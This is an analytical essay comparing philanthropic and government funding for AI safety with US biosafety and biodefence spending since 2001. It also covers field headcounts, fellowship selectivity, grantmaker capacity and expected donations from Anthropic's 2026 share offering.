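People often compare AI safety with biology because biological research, like AI, creates both benefits and hazards. A laboratory that studies how a flu virus spreads may help to design a vaccine, but a worker may catch the virus and start an outbreak. Biology has also had a sudden increase in safety funding. In late 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail, killing five people, and over the next three years one government institute's biodefence budget grew 38-fold. That is about 3.4-fold a year, close to the rate at which philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing in 2026.

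### Three separate budgets

"Biosafety spending" can mean three things. The first is research into how laboratory accidents happen and how to prevent them. The second is the cost of running laboratories safely, which includes sealed rooms, air filters, protective clothing and inspections. The third is biodefence, which prepares a country for attacks and outbreaks, largely with vaccines, drugs and detectors. The nearest equivalents in AI are, respectively, alignment research, monitoring and security at AI labs, and protection against misuse.

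| Budget | Best American figure | Share of a stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety research | Almost nothing in 2019; one proposal asked for $10 million a year | The proposal equals 0.02 percent of the NIH's 2026 budget |
| Running laboratories safely | No total; about $235 million a year for high-containment buildings, 2001–2008 | 0.8 percent of the NIH's 2005 budget |
| Biodefence research | $3.1 billion in 2004, including $1.8 billion at the NIH | The NIH's part was 6.5 percent of its budget |

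The figures for buildings and biodefence come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, which adds up spending by 11 federal departments and agencies. The 2026 total is the $48.7 billion reported in OncoDaily's *$48.7 Billion for Research, $116.8 Billion for HHS*.

The NIH funds only part of American life-science research, so these percentages would be lower as shares of the national total. If the NIH funded 28 percent of American medical research in 2004, as it did in 2008, its biodefence work made up about 1.8 percent of all American medical research spending.

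The US government publishes no total for biosafety research or for the cost of running laboratories safely. Even for biodefence, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense was still asking the White House budget office, in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), to combine the agencies' spending into one request. Outside estimates depend heavily on definitions. Sell and Watson (2013) counted $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence in the 2014 budget, but only 12 percent was for programmes with no other purpose. The rest also served goals such as public health, much as training a model to follow instructions serves both safety and sales.

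### Almost no research on laboratory accidents

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments with dangerous viruses and commissioned a study of their risks and benefits. Casagrande, who worked on that study, reports in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed* (2019) that basic data on laboratory accidents did not exist. Nobody knew how often workers contaminate their hands when they take off their gloves, or whether a second pair would help. European and American laboratories used different containment equipment for the same kinds of virus, and no data showed whether the difference mattered.

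Casagrande found almost no federal money for such research and no agency responsible for it. Private companies funded some of the little research that existed, often to promote their own products. A federal task force had recommended more research in 2009, but no comprehensive programme followed within ten years. By contrast, the government spent more than $150 million a year on road safety research.

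Casagrande's proposed $10 million a year was just under 0.2 percent of the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most research on pathogens. The money would pay for studies in which, for example, researchers watch people work in mock laboratories and count their spills. The sum could be small because training laboratories already had the equipment and there were few researchers to fund. Casagrande expected the budget to grow as the money attracted more researchers.

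American agencies value a life at $10 million, so this programme would pay for itself if it saved an average of one life a year. It could do that by lowering the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million Americans by one in a million. Nobody has shown that the research would achieve this, but the requirement is so low that spending almost nothing looks like a mistake.

### Containment and compliance

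Most biosafety money goes into applying methods that engineers already understand. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and the top two, BSL-3 and BSL-4, are known as high containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Containment Level 3 Laboratories* (Pastorino, de Lamballerie and Charrel, 2017) describes what the third level requires in Europe. Air must flow inward and leave through fine filters, the ventilation must replace the room's air at least six times an hour even when nobody is working, and the laboratory must check its systems every year.

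Federal agencies spent or requested about $1.9 billion for at least 20 new or improved high-containment facilities between 2001 and 2008, which was 9 percent of all biodefence research funding in that period. One planned laboratory for animal diseases was expected to cost $1.14 billion.

Running costs are harder to find. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories worldwide, 47 percent of them, or about 1,650, in the United States. If containment adds $200,000 a year to each American laboratory's running costs, the national total is $330 million, or 0.7 percent of the NIH's budget. If it adds $1 million, the total is $1.65 billion, or 3.4 percent. Both costs per laboratory are invented, so the true total could lie outside this range.

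Some safety spending is hidden inside research budgets. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes a survey of American scientists who worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most tightly. About 40 percent said they had used research money to pay for required security upgrades. Budget records would count that money as research, so they would understate spending on safety. The same could happen at an AI lab where each research team pays to monitor its own experiments.

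### The surge after the anthrax letters

The biodefence surge began with the 2003 budget. In *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002), Fauci, then NIAID's director, described a proposed increase of $1.5 billion for the institute, the largest for any NIH institute up to that time. The table uses figures from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The last two columns count NIAID's research project grants, and the 2005 counts are estimates.

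| Budget year | Biodefence ($ million) | Other research ($ million) | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

Biodefence rose from 2 percent of NIAID's budget in 2001 to 39 percent in 2004. The number of biodefence grants grew ninefold by 2005, while the average grant roughly doubled, from about $280,000 to $550,000. NIAID therefore relied much more on adding grants than the NIH did when Congress doubled the NIH's whole budget. But these grants used only 30 percent of NIAID's biodefence money in 2004, so they were only part of how it absorbed the increase.

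In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter in Science arguing that biodefence had diverted resources from other research on microbes. NIAID replied that the government would have given the $1.5 billion to another agency if the NIH had not received it. It also pointed out that its budget for other research had grown by more than 50 percent since 2000, about as fast as the rest of the NIH.

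NIAID found faults in the letter's evidence. The microbiologists had compared grants from five full years with grants from four years and four months, and had counted grants from only four of the 30 committees that reviewed proposals in the relevant area. NIAID was defending its own budget, but its figures make it hard to argue that biodefence took money away from other research.

The microbiologists had a stronger argument that biodefence was drawing researchers away from other fields. The number of NIAID's other grants fell by 6 percent between 2003 and 2005, which the institute blamed on rising costs. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence, it answered that they would still be adding to knowledge of infectious disease. New funding can therefore draw scientists away from other work even when it leaves every other budget intact. Alignment funding may bring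 an extra benefit if it draws people from capability research, but it could cause a serious loss if it draws them from computer security.

NIAID also began using biodefence funds for some existing work on anthrax and plague, which general microbiology funds had paid for before 2003. This freed money for research on other microbes, but it also means that biodefence spending grew more than biodefence research did.

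### What the surge produced

The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose substantially after 2002, but each paper cost much more. Morse reports a study by Dias and colleagues that counted papers per million dollars of research funding and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the select-agent rules do not cover, as a comparison.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
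|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82 percent |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57 percent |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | −35 percent |

If the cost of an anthrax paper had risen only as fast as that of a *Klebsiella* paper, a million dollars would have funded about 11 anthrax papers instead of 3. For Ebola, it would have funded about 9 instead of 6.

New security rules arrived at almost the same time as the money, so the study cannot show how much of the decline each caused. Morse adds that experiments with animals in high containment became more expensive, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The delay between funding and publication may also explain part of the decline. The decline is still large enough to suggest that the new money bought much less research per dollar than the old.

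Dias and colleagues found that many scientists entered research with live select agents after 2002 but that many of them soon left, perhaps because they were students who changed fields after graduating. Nothing similar happened in research on *Klebsiella*. A surge in alignment funding could likewise produce many first papers without building a lasting group of experts.

As evidence of benefits, NIAID reported that its funding for tuberculosis research rose by 105 percent between 2000 and 2004, and its funding for *Salmonella* research by 270 percent, but these spending increases do not show what the research discovered. Setting aside money for vaccines and drugs also does not guarantee that anyone will deliver them. Congress provided about $3.4 billion for Project BioShield, a programme to buy such products, but by 2007 the government had cancelled one of its major contracts.

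### More laboratories and little oversight

The surge also created new hazards. *Oversight Without Obstruction* reports that the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990 and built three more by 2000. After the 2001 attacks, institutions built or planned another ten.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried to count the wider group of high-containment laboratories. Its report *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) lists 415 laboratories registered to work with select agents in 2004, 1,362 in 2008 and 1,495 in 2010. These figures leave out laboratories not registered for that work, and some of the increase may come from existing laboratories registering. The White House science office disputed that there had been any expansion, but it could not point to a better count because no agency was responsible for tracking the total,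 as GAO had found in 2007.

GAO was concerned that each additional laboratory adds to the national risk, even if every laboratory is as safe as before. If each laboratory has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one such accident that year is 34 percent with 415 laboratories and 78 percent with 1,495.

GAO recommended in 2009 that a single body assess how many laboratories the country needed and develop national standards for building and running them. Three years later, neither the assessment nor the standards existed. The president's national security staff had declined to create such a body, saying this would be a poor use of resources. In 2016, after a series of safety lapses, GAO was still asking departments to strengthen their oversight.

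Oversight also received very little money. In 2005 the two agencies that regulated select agents spent about $8 million doing so, compared with $3.1 billion for biodefence research. Investigators later concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had probably come from a federal laboratory, so biodefence research may have been the source of the danger that prompted the surge in spending.

The safety record was better than one might expect from these numbers. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 639 possible releases of select agents but no thefts, and the releases infected only 11 workers. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of an accident that might happen once in a century and kill millions.

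Alignment research has a similar problem when it requires access to powerful models. Each outside group that receives a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, increases the risk of theft. A larger budget for this kind of research should therefore include money for security from the start.

### When science itself raises the risk

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science is still worthwhile if it also helps people make dangerous viruses. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Davidson's comparable figure for the marginal dollar was 45 times.

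In Clancy's model, these benefits outweigh the harm unless new biological dangers kill an extra 0.15 percent of the world's population, or about 12 million people, every year. He compares this threshold with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were experts in the relevant subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

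The median expert gave an 8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 1.5 percent. If the experts are right and such a pathogen kills exactly 1 percent, the expected loss spread over 25 years is about 0.003 percent of the population a year, or one-fiftieth of Clancy's threshold. The pathogen would have to kill about half of humanity for the expected loss to reach that threshold.

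Whether science should go faster also depends on the risk of extinction. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being, then in one version of the model science should not go faster. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to hold. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Better data on the returns to research would not settle the disagreement about extinction risk.

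Clancy's model covers faster or slower science and does not estimate what a dollar of safety research achieves, but it does provide a benchmark. Slowing science by a dollar's worth gives up about 70 units of benefit, or 45 at Davidson's margin, so safety research funded from the general science budget must do at least that much good. If it does, it is better than cutting science, because it reduces the danger and preserves most of the benefits. If no safety project meets that standard and the danger is severe, slowing science becomes the better choice.

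Two of the economic models that Clancy reviews support spending more on safety as countries grow richer. In a 2016 model by Charles Jones, people with plenty to consume care more about surviving to enjoy it, so a rich society shifts its inventors towards safety. Clancy notes that rich countries have in fact devoted a growing share of research to health. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, faster growth can reduce the total danger, even if it raises the danger in each year, because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

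Safety research may not be ready in time under either model. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful technologies are so closely connected that any separation between them would probably disappear within a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if advanced AI soon provides better defences. His reply is a reason to fund safety research that can produce results before the danger arrives, and this timing matters at least as much in AI.

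Clancy leaves AI risk out of his calculation partly because companies drive progress in AI, while universities still make most fundamental advances in biology. A government can slow progress in biology by withholding grants, but it would need rules or taxes to slow AI labs, which pay for their own research.

### Policy and philanthropy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to pause or review research that might make pathogens more dangerous. A permanent policy followed on 28 July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH calls it the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen harmful new abilities such as spreading more easily. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules covered a limited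 list of pathogens, while the new policy covers research based on its possible consequences.

A broad rule can also stop useful work. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article adds that researchers who break the new policy can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Other experts said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

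Westover and Sheffield make the same trade-off in their strict definition of capability research, which deliberately includes some harmless AI projects. The tuberculosis projects show that such mistakes can be common and can affect research with clear benefits.

The NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Wider rules will probably increase spending on compliance, but they will not by themselves produce the research Casagrande wanted into which precautions prevent accidents.

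CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that federal agencies want $53.5 billion over three years for vaccines, drugs and other defences against health emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. But the 2027 budget request for the main preparedness agency is $3.3 billion, $355 million less than the year before, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. The $53.5 billion is the agencies' own judgment of what they need, so it is weak evidence of what the money would achieve. The same would be true of a similar request from AI safety organisations.

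Some philanthropists now give far more to AI than to biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated roughly $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 11 to 1. The fund used to spread its money more evenly, but some of the organisations it supports have since moved into AI.

One funder's choices are weak evidence, and the ratio does not show that AI safety should get 11 times as much money overall. The US government already spends billions on biodefence, far more than governments spend on AI safety, so a donor may reasonably put most of its money into AI safety. Biosafety research is an exception, because in 2019 the government spent almost nothing on it either.

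### What the comparison can support

Biology gives wildly different targets for AI depending on which budget one chooses. Applied to the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the shares in the first table give these amounts:

| Share taken from biology | Amount per quarter |
|---|---|
| Proposed biosafety research, 0.02 percent | $2 million |
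| High-containment buildings, 0.8 percent | $80 million |
| NIH biodefence research, 6.5 percent | $650 million |

The rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, $330 million, is 160 times the lowest amount in the table and half the highest. Someone could therefore argue either that AI labs spend plenty on safety or that they spend too little by choosing which row to compare it with.

Biosafety research is the closest equivalent to alignment research, but its low share of spending was probably a mistake, so it is a poor target for alignment. Both kinds of research protect people who do not pay for them, so both may be neglected for the same reason.

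Unlike alignment research, biosafety mostly applies known measures, and even the research it lacks would largely test existing gloves, filters and training. Alignment research still has to find many of its methods, which may take many failed attempts and a lot of compute, so it could justify a much larger share of spending than biosafety research does. It could also fail however much money it receives. As with nuclear plants, biology's containment costs are a better guide to what AI labs should expect to pay for monitoring and security than to what they should spend on alignment research.

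The comparison with biosafety is more useful for understanding how a field grows. In Casagrande's account, biosafety had few researchers mainly because it had little money, and without researchers it produced no results that might attract more funding. A funder who counted researchers in 2019 could therefore have wrongly concluded that the field had no room for $10 million a year.

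## Surveys and headcounts: researchers, managers and grantmakers

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public count. As with biosafety, the headcount alone doesn't show how much more money the field could use. It helps more to know which group will become scarce first as funding grows: newcomers, experienced researchers, people who can run organisations, or grantmakers.

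### Counting the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 67 active organisations that do technical safety research, with 604 full-time workers between them. Another 49 organisations work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects, with about 500. The author made an intuitive guess at each headcount after looking at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. For the big labs, the guess rests mostly on how much safety research they publish.

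The count is probably too low. It lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, while one reader put the number above 40, and it leaves out people who split their time between safety and other work. The figures for past years have also risen with each new version of the list. From this, one reader inferred that the true total could be 1.5 to 2 times the published figure. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the rise comes from a change of method. The new version assumes that every organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, which inflates the figures for early years.

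The same assumption makes the field's growth look slower than it was. The fitted curve gives 21 percent a year for technical workers, while the author's separate estimates of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply 26 percent. Some of that increase comes from better counting, because the later list is more complete.

A newer count, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), covers only the companies. It estimates that four labs have about 373 safety staff, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That is 3.4 percent of all the labs' employees, including sales and support staff, so safety's share of the research staff must be higher. Adding the 373 to the 1,100 would count many people twice.

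### Dollars per person

Dividing philanthropic spending by the number of workers gives a rough check on whether funding is growing faster than the workforce. The table uses the 2025 headcount for both years, and the last column doubles that headcount to allow for the largest undercount that a reader suggested.

| Philanthropic money for AI safety | Per person, if 1,100 people | Per person, if 2,200 people |
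|---|---|---|
| 2025: about $550 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 2026: about $1.8 billion | $1.6 million | $820,000 |

If the field grows by a quarter in 2026, the figures in the bottom row would fall by a fifth, but they would still be far above the 2025 figures and above what most researchers cost.

The headcount also includes lab employees, whom philanthropists don't pay. If 300 of the 1,100 work at labs, this year's money comes to $2.25 million for each of the other 800.

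Not all of this money is for 2026, however. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and a three-year grant of $68 million to Epoch AI. Some of the money buys compute, and some pays for work outside the two lists of organisations.

These figures are also averages, and the cost at the margin may be much higher. If the field grows by a quarter, it adds 275 people, and this year's extra $1.25 billion comes to about $4.5 million for each of them. That would be very poor value if the money bought nothing else, but it could also be paying for people organisations will hire in 2027 and 2028. To find out, someone would have to collect grantees' accounts and separate new salaries from pay rises, compute and unspent reserves.

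### Plenty of newcomers

The best records of people trying to enter the field come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. About 600 reached the last stage, 120 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The acceptance rate was about 5 percent, compared with 33 percent in summer 2022.

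Other programmes are just as selective. The fellowship behind *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates its own acceptance rate at 3.5 percent and describes rates below 5 percent as very common. These rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, since many apply to several programmes. Someone who applies to ten programmes, with an independent 4 percent chance at each, has about a one-in-three chance of at least one offer.

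It's unclear how good the rejected applicants are. MATS found that what people write in their applications explains at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate them. A coding test that helped decide who got in did not predict those ratings at all. Some of the 63 people on the waiting list would probably have done as well as some of the 120 with offers. We can't assume this of all 2,200 applicants, because even among those who reached the last stage, mentors hardly ever wanted the lowest-scoring 10–20%.

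MATS could test this cheaply by using a lottery to fill its last places from among borderline applicants. Under the assumptions used earlier for alignment grants, detecting a 50 percent effect on later research output takes about 63 people in each group. Two or three cohorts would probably supply enough borderline applicants.

These programmes are not small for lack of money. According to MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026), each fellow receives a ten-week stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. Another 120 fellows would need about $3.6 million in stipends and compute, or 0.2 percent of this year's philanthropic money. MATS is growing, with three cohorts a year instead of two and plans to fill more than 40 staff posts.

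In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, on where the fellows end up. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni now work full time in AI safety or security, but warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and that more successful alumni are more likely to answer. If 60 percent of alumni answered such a survey and 80 percent of those worked in the field, the true share among all alumni could be from 48 to 88 percent. The figure also doesn't show how many would have entered the field without the fellowship.

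Many trainees go on to work at the labs. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and more than 40 percent of the first cohort joined the company full-time. A foundation that funds training may therefore be supplying staff to companies that could easily have paid for the training themselves, although those people may well do useful safety research there.

Fellowships across the field could produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people in the 2025 count. If 80 percent of them found jobs in AI safety, the field would grow to more than two and a half times its size in a year, far faster than it has ever grown. Some fellows will attend two programmes and others will return to their degrees, but there won't be posts for most of the rest unless organisations expand much faster than they have so far. The field is therefore not limited by a shortage of newcomers.

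### Too few people to supervise them

In late 2025 MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They complained most about a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations look for people who need almost no guidance. They rely mostly on the judgment of colleagues who have worked with a candidate, because a bad hire would use up supervision that they can't spare.

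Job advertisements fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected all 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations listed on their own hiring systems on 17 June 2026. Only 6 percent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. Eight organisations are a small sample, and titles such as "chief of staff" show demand for managers as much as for researchers. But the snapshot is a useful check because it doesn't depend on what managers tell an interviewer.

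A rough calculation shows how supervision can limit growth. Suppose each senior researcher trains three newcomers at a time, training takes three years, and one in three trainees becomes able to supervise others. If no supervisors leave, their number doubles every three years, which is growth of 26 percent a year. The count of technical workers rose at about that rate between 2022 and 2025. The inputs are invented and the match may be a coincidence, but if training works this way, tripling a field's budget in a year would do little to speed it up.

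Funders could loosen the limit by helping more trainees reach the senior level or by freeing supervisors from other work. Research managers can do some of this by keeping projects on course and coaching junior staff, and they need not be outstanding scientists themselves.

The shortage varies between organisations. MATS Research found that some large organisations clearly had room for more people but could not get approval for new posts. More foundation money would not help there, but a lab's management could help by approving the posts.

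The interviews also suggest that demand for junior staff will fall further. AI tools help senior staff more, because experienced engineers notice and correct bad AI-written code, while beginners often accept it. Employers expect to need fewer people for routine experiments within two to five years. If they are right, many of this year's fellows are training for jobs that will soon disappear.

That forecast deserves some caution, because when a reader asked how well the predictions in the study's 2024 version had held up, MATS Research said it had not formally checked. That version, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, drew on 31 interviews and found that labs wanted people who could work quickly through a backlog of experiments.

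### Small organisations that all want to grow

The 2025 count averages nine or ten people per organisation. A group that small can manage with a founder and a few researchers. According to the 2024 interviews, organisations start to look for managers and good communicators as well when they have 10 to 30 people.

Many organisations are now going through that stage at the same time. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, will grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year, while starting a policy team and a fellowship for at least 20 people. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and MATS wants to double in size, according to MATS's *Recruiting Lead*. Each needs someone who can run finances, hiring and projects for a larger staff, and they are competing for the few people who have done such work and also know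 AI safety.

Starting new organisations avoids some of the problems of expanding existing ones, but it requires founders. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially those now at leading labs, could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund them. MATS has added a track for future founders.

The evidence that founders are scarce is weaker than the evidence about supervisors. People in the field often report a shortage, but no incubator appears to have published figures on how many good candidates it gets. People started at least 24 organisations in 2024, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage, although nobody knows how many of them will do important work.

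### Resolution's conditional $160 million

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, is an example of funding an organisation before it has the staff to use the money. Resolution is a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. It aims to speed up rigorous alignment research, partly by having AI systems do some of the mathematical reasoning. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) reports that the nonprofit was founded in June 2026 and announced the grant in July.

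Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a certain base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. Resolution can tell candidates that there is money for growth, and Coefficient Giving can use the $52 million elsewhere if Resolution doesn't grow. Resolution can also pass on a small part of the base to other alignment researchers.

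Only a third of the grant depends on the condition. At $1 million per researcher per year, including compute, the rest would pay for 36 researchers for three years, a large commitment to an organisation that was about a month old.

Hiring success is also an imperfect sign that the field has grown. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it won't match the shares that leading labs give their staff. If it hired 30 researchers, 20 of them from other alignment groups, it would meet a target of 30, but the field would gain only ten people, plus whatever extra the 20 achieve by working together. A better condition would give more weight to recruits from outside alignment research, and a later instalment could depend on results.

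### Grantmakers as the bottleneck

Someone has to find and check each project before a foundation pays for it. Hazell, who made AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving until early 2026, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this full time for AI safety. He spent 20 minutes on this figure and has little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90.

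With 30 to 60 grantmakers, last year's $550 million averaged $9 million to $18 million each. If their number hasn't changed, this year's $1.8 billion averages $30 million to $60 million each. According to Hazell, they were already stretched. He regularly saw proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were plausibly good enough. Coefficient Giving also paused an open call for AI policy proposals, partly to free staff to seek out projects themselves.

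A shortage of grantmakers doesn't set a fixed limit on spending, because funders have several ways to give more with the same staff. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead grantmaker. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, about as much as in all of 2025.

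A staff shortage can change what the money goes to, however. One $160 million grant takes much less staff time than 160 grants of $1 million, so a foundation with too few staff is likely to favour large grants to people it already knows. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made in its work on global catastrophic risks date from this year. If the Energy Department's better results from small awards carry over to alignment, funders may be missing good small projects, which take the most staff time to find.

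80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving as saying that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that the money would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. The benefit of the hire is therefore the value of making those grants a year sooner, not the full $30 million. If a grant loses a fifth of its value when it is delayed by a year, the hire is worth about $6 million, which is many times a salary. Grants lose more value from a delay if powerful AI is close.

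### Finding projects or creating them

Grantmakers can speed up spending only if there are good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, once doubted that there were many. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving, but when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found.

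Hazell and his former colleague Jake Mendel answer that funders should not wait for finished proposals. Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better ones, by describing research he would like to fund, suggesting ideas to researchers or urging applicants to be more ambitious. A funder who wanted a finished plan for a programme the size of MATS would have found nothing to support, because MATS began as a side project by students, with five fellows and a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. It now takes about 100 fellows at a time.

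Both accounts can be true. A field may have few finished proposals because nobody with money has asked for them. The disagreement is over how many good projects grantmakers can create before they run out of people to lead them. MATS shows that grantmakers can help create a good project, but funders tend to remember their successes, and Hazell admits that many of the best examples are too sensitive to share. A list of every project Coefficient Giving's staff helped create, including the failures, would be much better evidence.

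The way funders choose grants makes their grants hard for outsiders to study. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grantmakers as relying mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Economists may therefore find no scores to use in a cutoff study.

### Weighing the testimony of insiders

Nearly everyone who reports these shortages has some interest in them. Hazell left one foundation to join another and encourages readers to consider careers in grantmaking. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, where its guide's author used to work. MATS Research's study of what employers need ends with an appeal for donations and thanks the three funders that support it. Resolution already expects to need more than its $160 million. Disclosing these interests is to their credit, but people who share funders and former employers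 can also share mistakes, so their reports are not fully independent evidence.

Grantmakers and hiring managers are most reliable about events they saw. Hazell knows whether proposals waited in a queue, and a hiring manager knows whether a post stayed empty. Neither can know how much safer AI would be if the proposal had been funded or the post filled. A manager may also call a post impossible to fill when the problem is low pay or an unrealistic job description.

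Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Favaloro was setting up a new grantmaking team when he reported how few excellent projects he had found. Employers who depend on grants could easily have blamed a lack of money, but the ones MATS Research interviewed mostly blamed a lack of supervisors, even where funding was available.

Funders could make their claims easier to check by recording every proposal they judged good enough but turned down for lack of time. After two years, they could see which projects went ahead anyway, which were dropped, and what the applicants did instead.

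### Money that depends on share prices

The shortage of grantmakers will matter even more if a large new source of donations arrives. Anthropic priced its first public share offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes the charitable commitments tied to the company's shares. Anthropic has put 5 percent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares of their own, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give.

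At $95 a share, all this was worth about $156 billion. Four days after the first trading session, the price was $87.64 and the total was about $144 billion. Each one-dollar move in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. The gifts Anthropic has already announced include $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable for making grants. The employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $70 billion at $87.64. The table shows how much would go to AI safety under different choices by the donors, ignoring investment gains.

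| Share of the $70 billion for AI safety | Years over which donors spend it | Per year at $87.64 a share | Per year if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 | $350 million | $175 million |
| 20 percent | 5 | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion |

The donors' priorities and speed matter more here than a halving of the share price would. This money would add a fifth to the present philanthropic total in the first row and more than double it in the second.

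Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes these promises as voluntary and revocable. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, and other holders up to 180 days. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until the spring of 2027. Even then, some of the money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors a tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for passing the money on.

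Coefficient Giving is already preparing for the wave of donations. It argues that money received now is worth more to organisations than money received in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It hopes that enlarging them today will help them use later donations well. This is a sensible way to build absorptive capacity, but it repeats the gamble that American universities took while the NIH budget was doubling. If the donations are late or small, the enlarged organisations will compete for funding that hasn't grown as they have.

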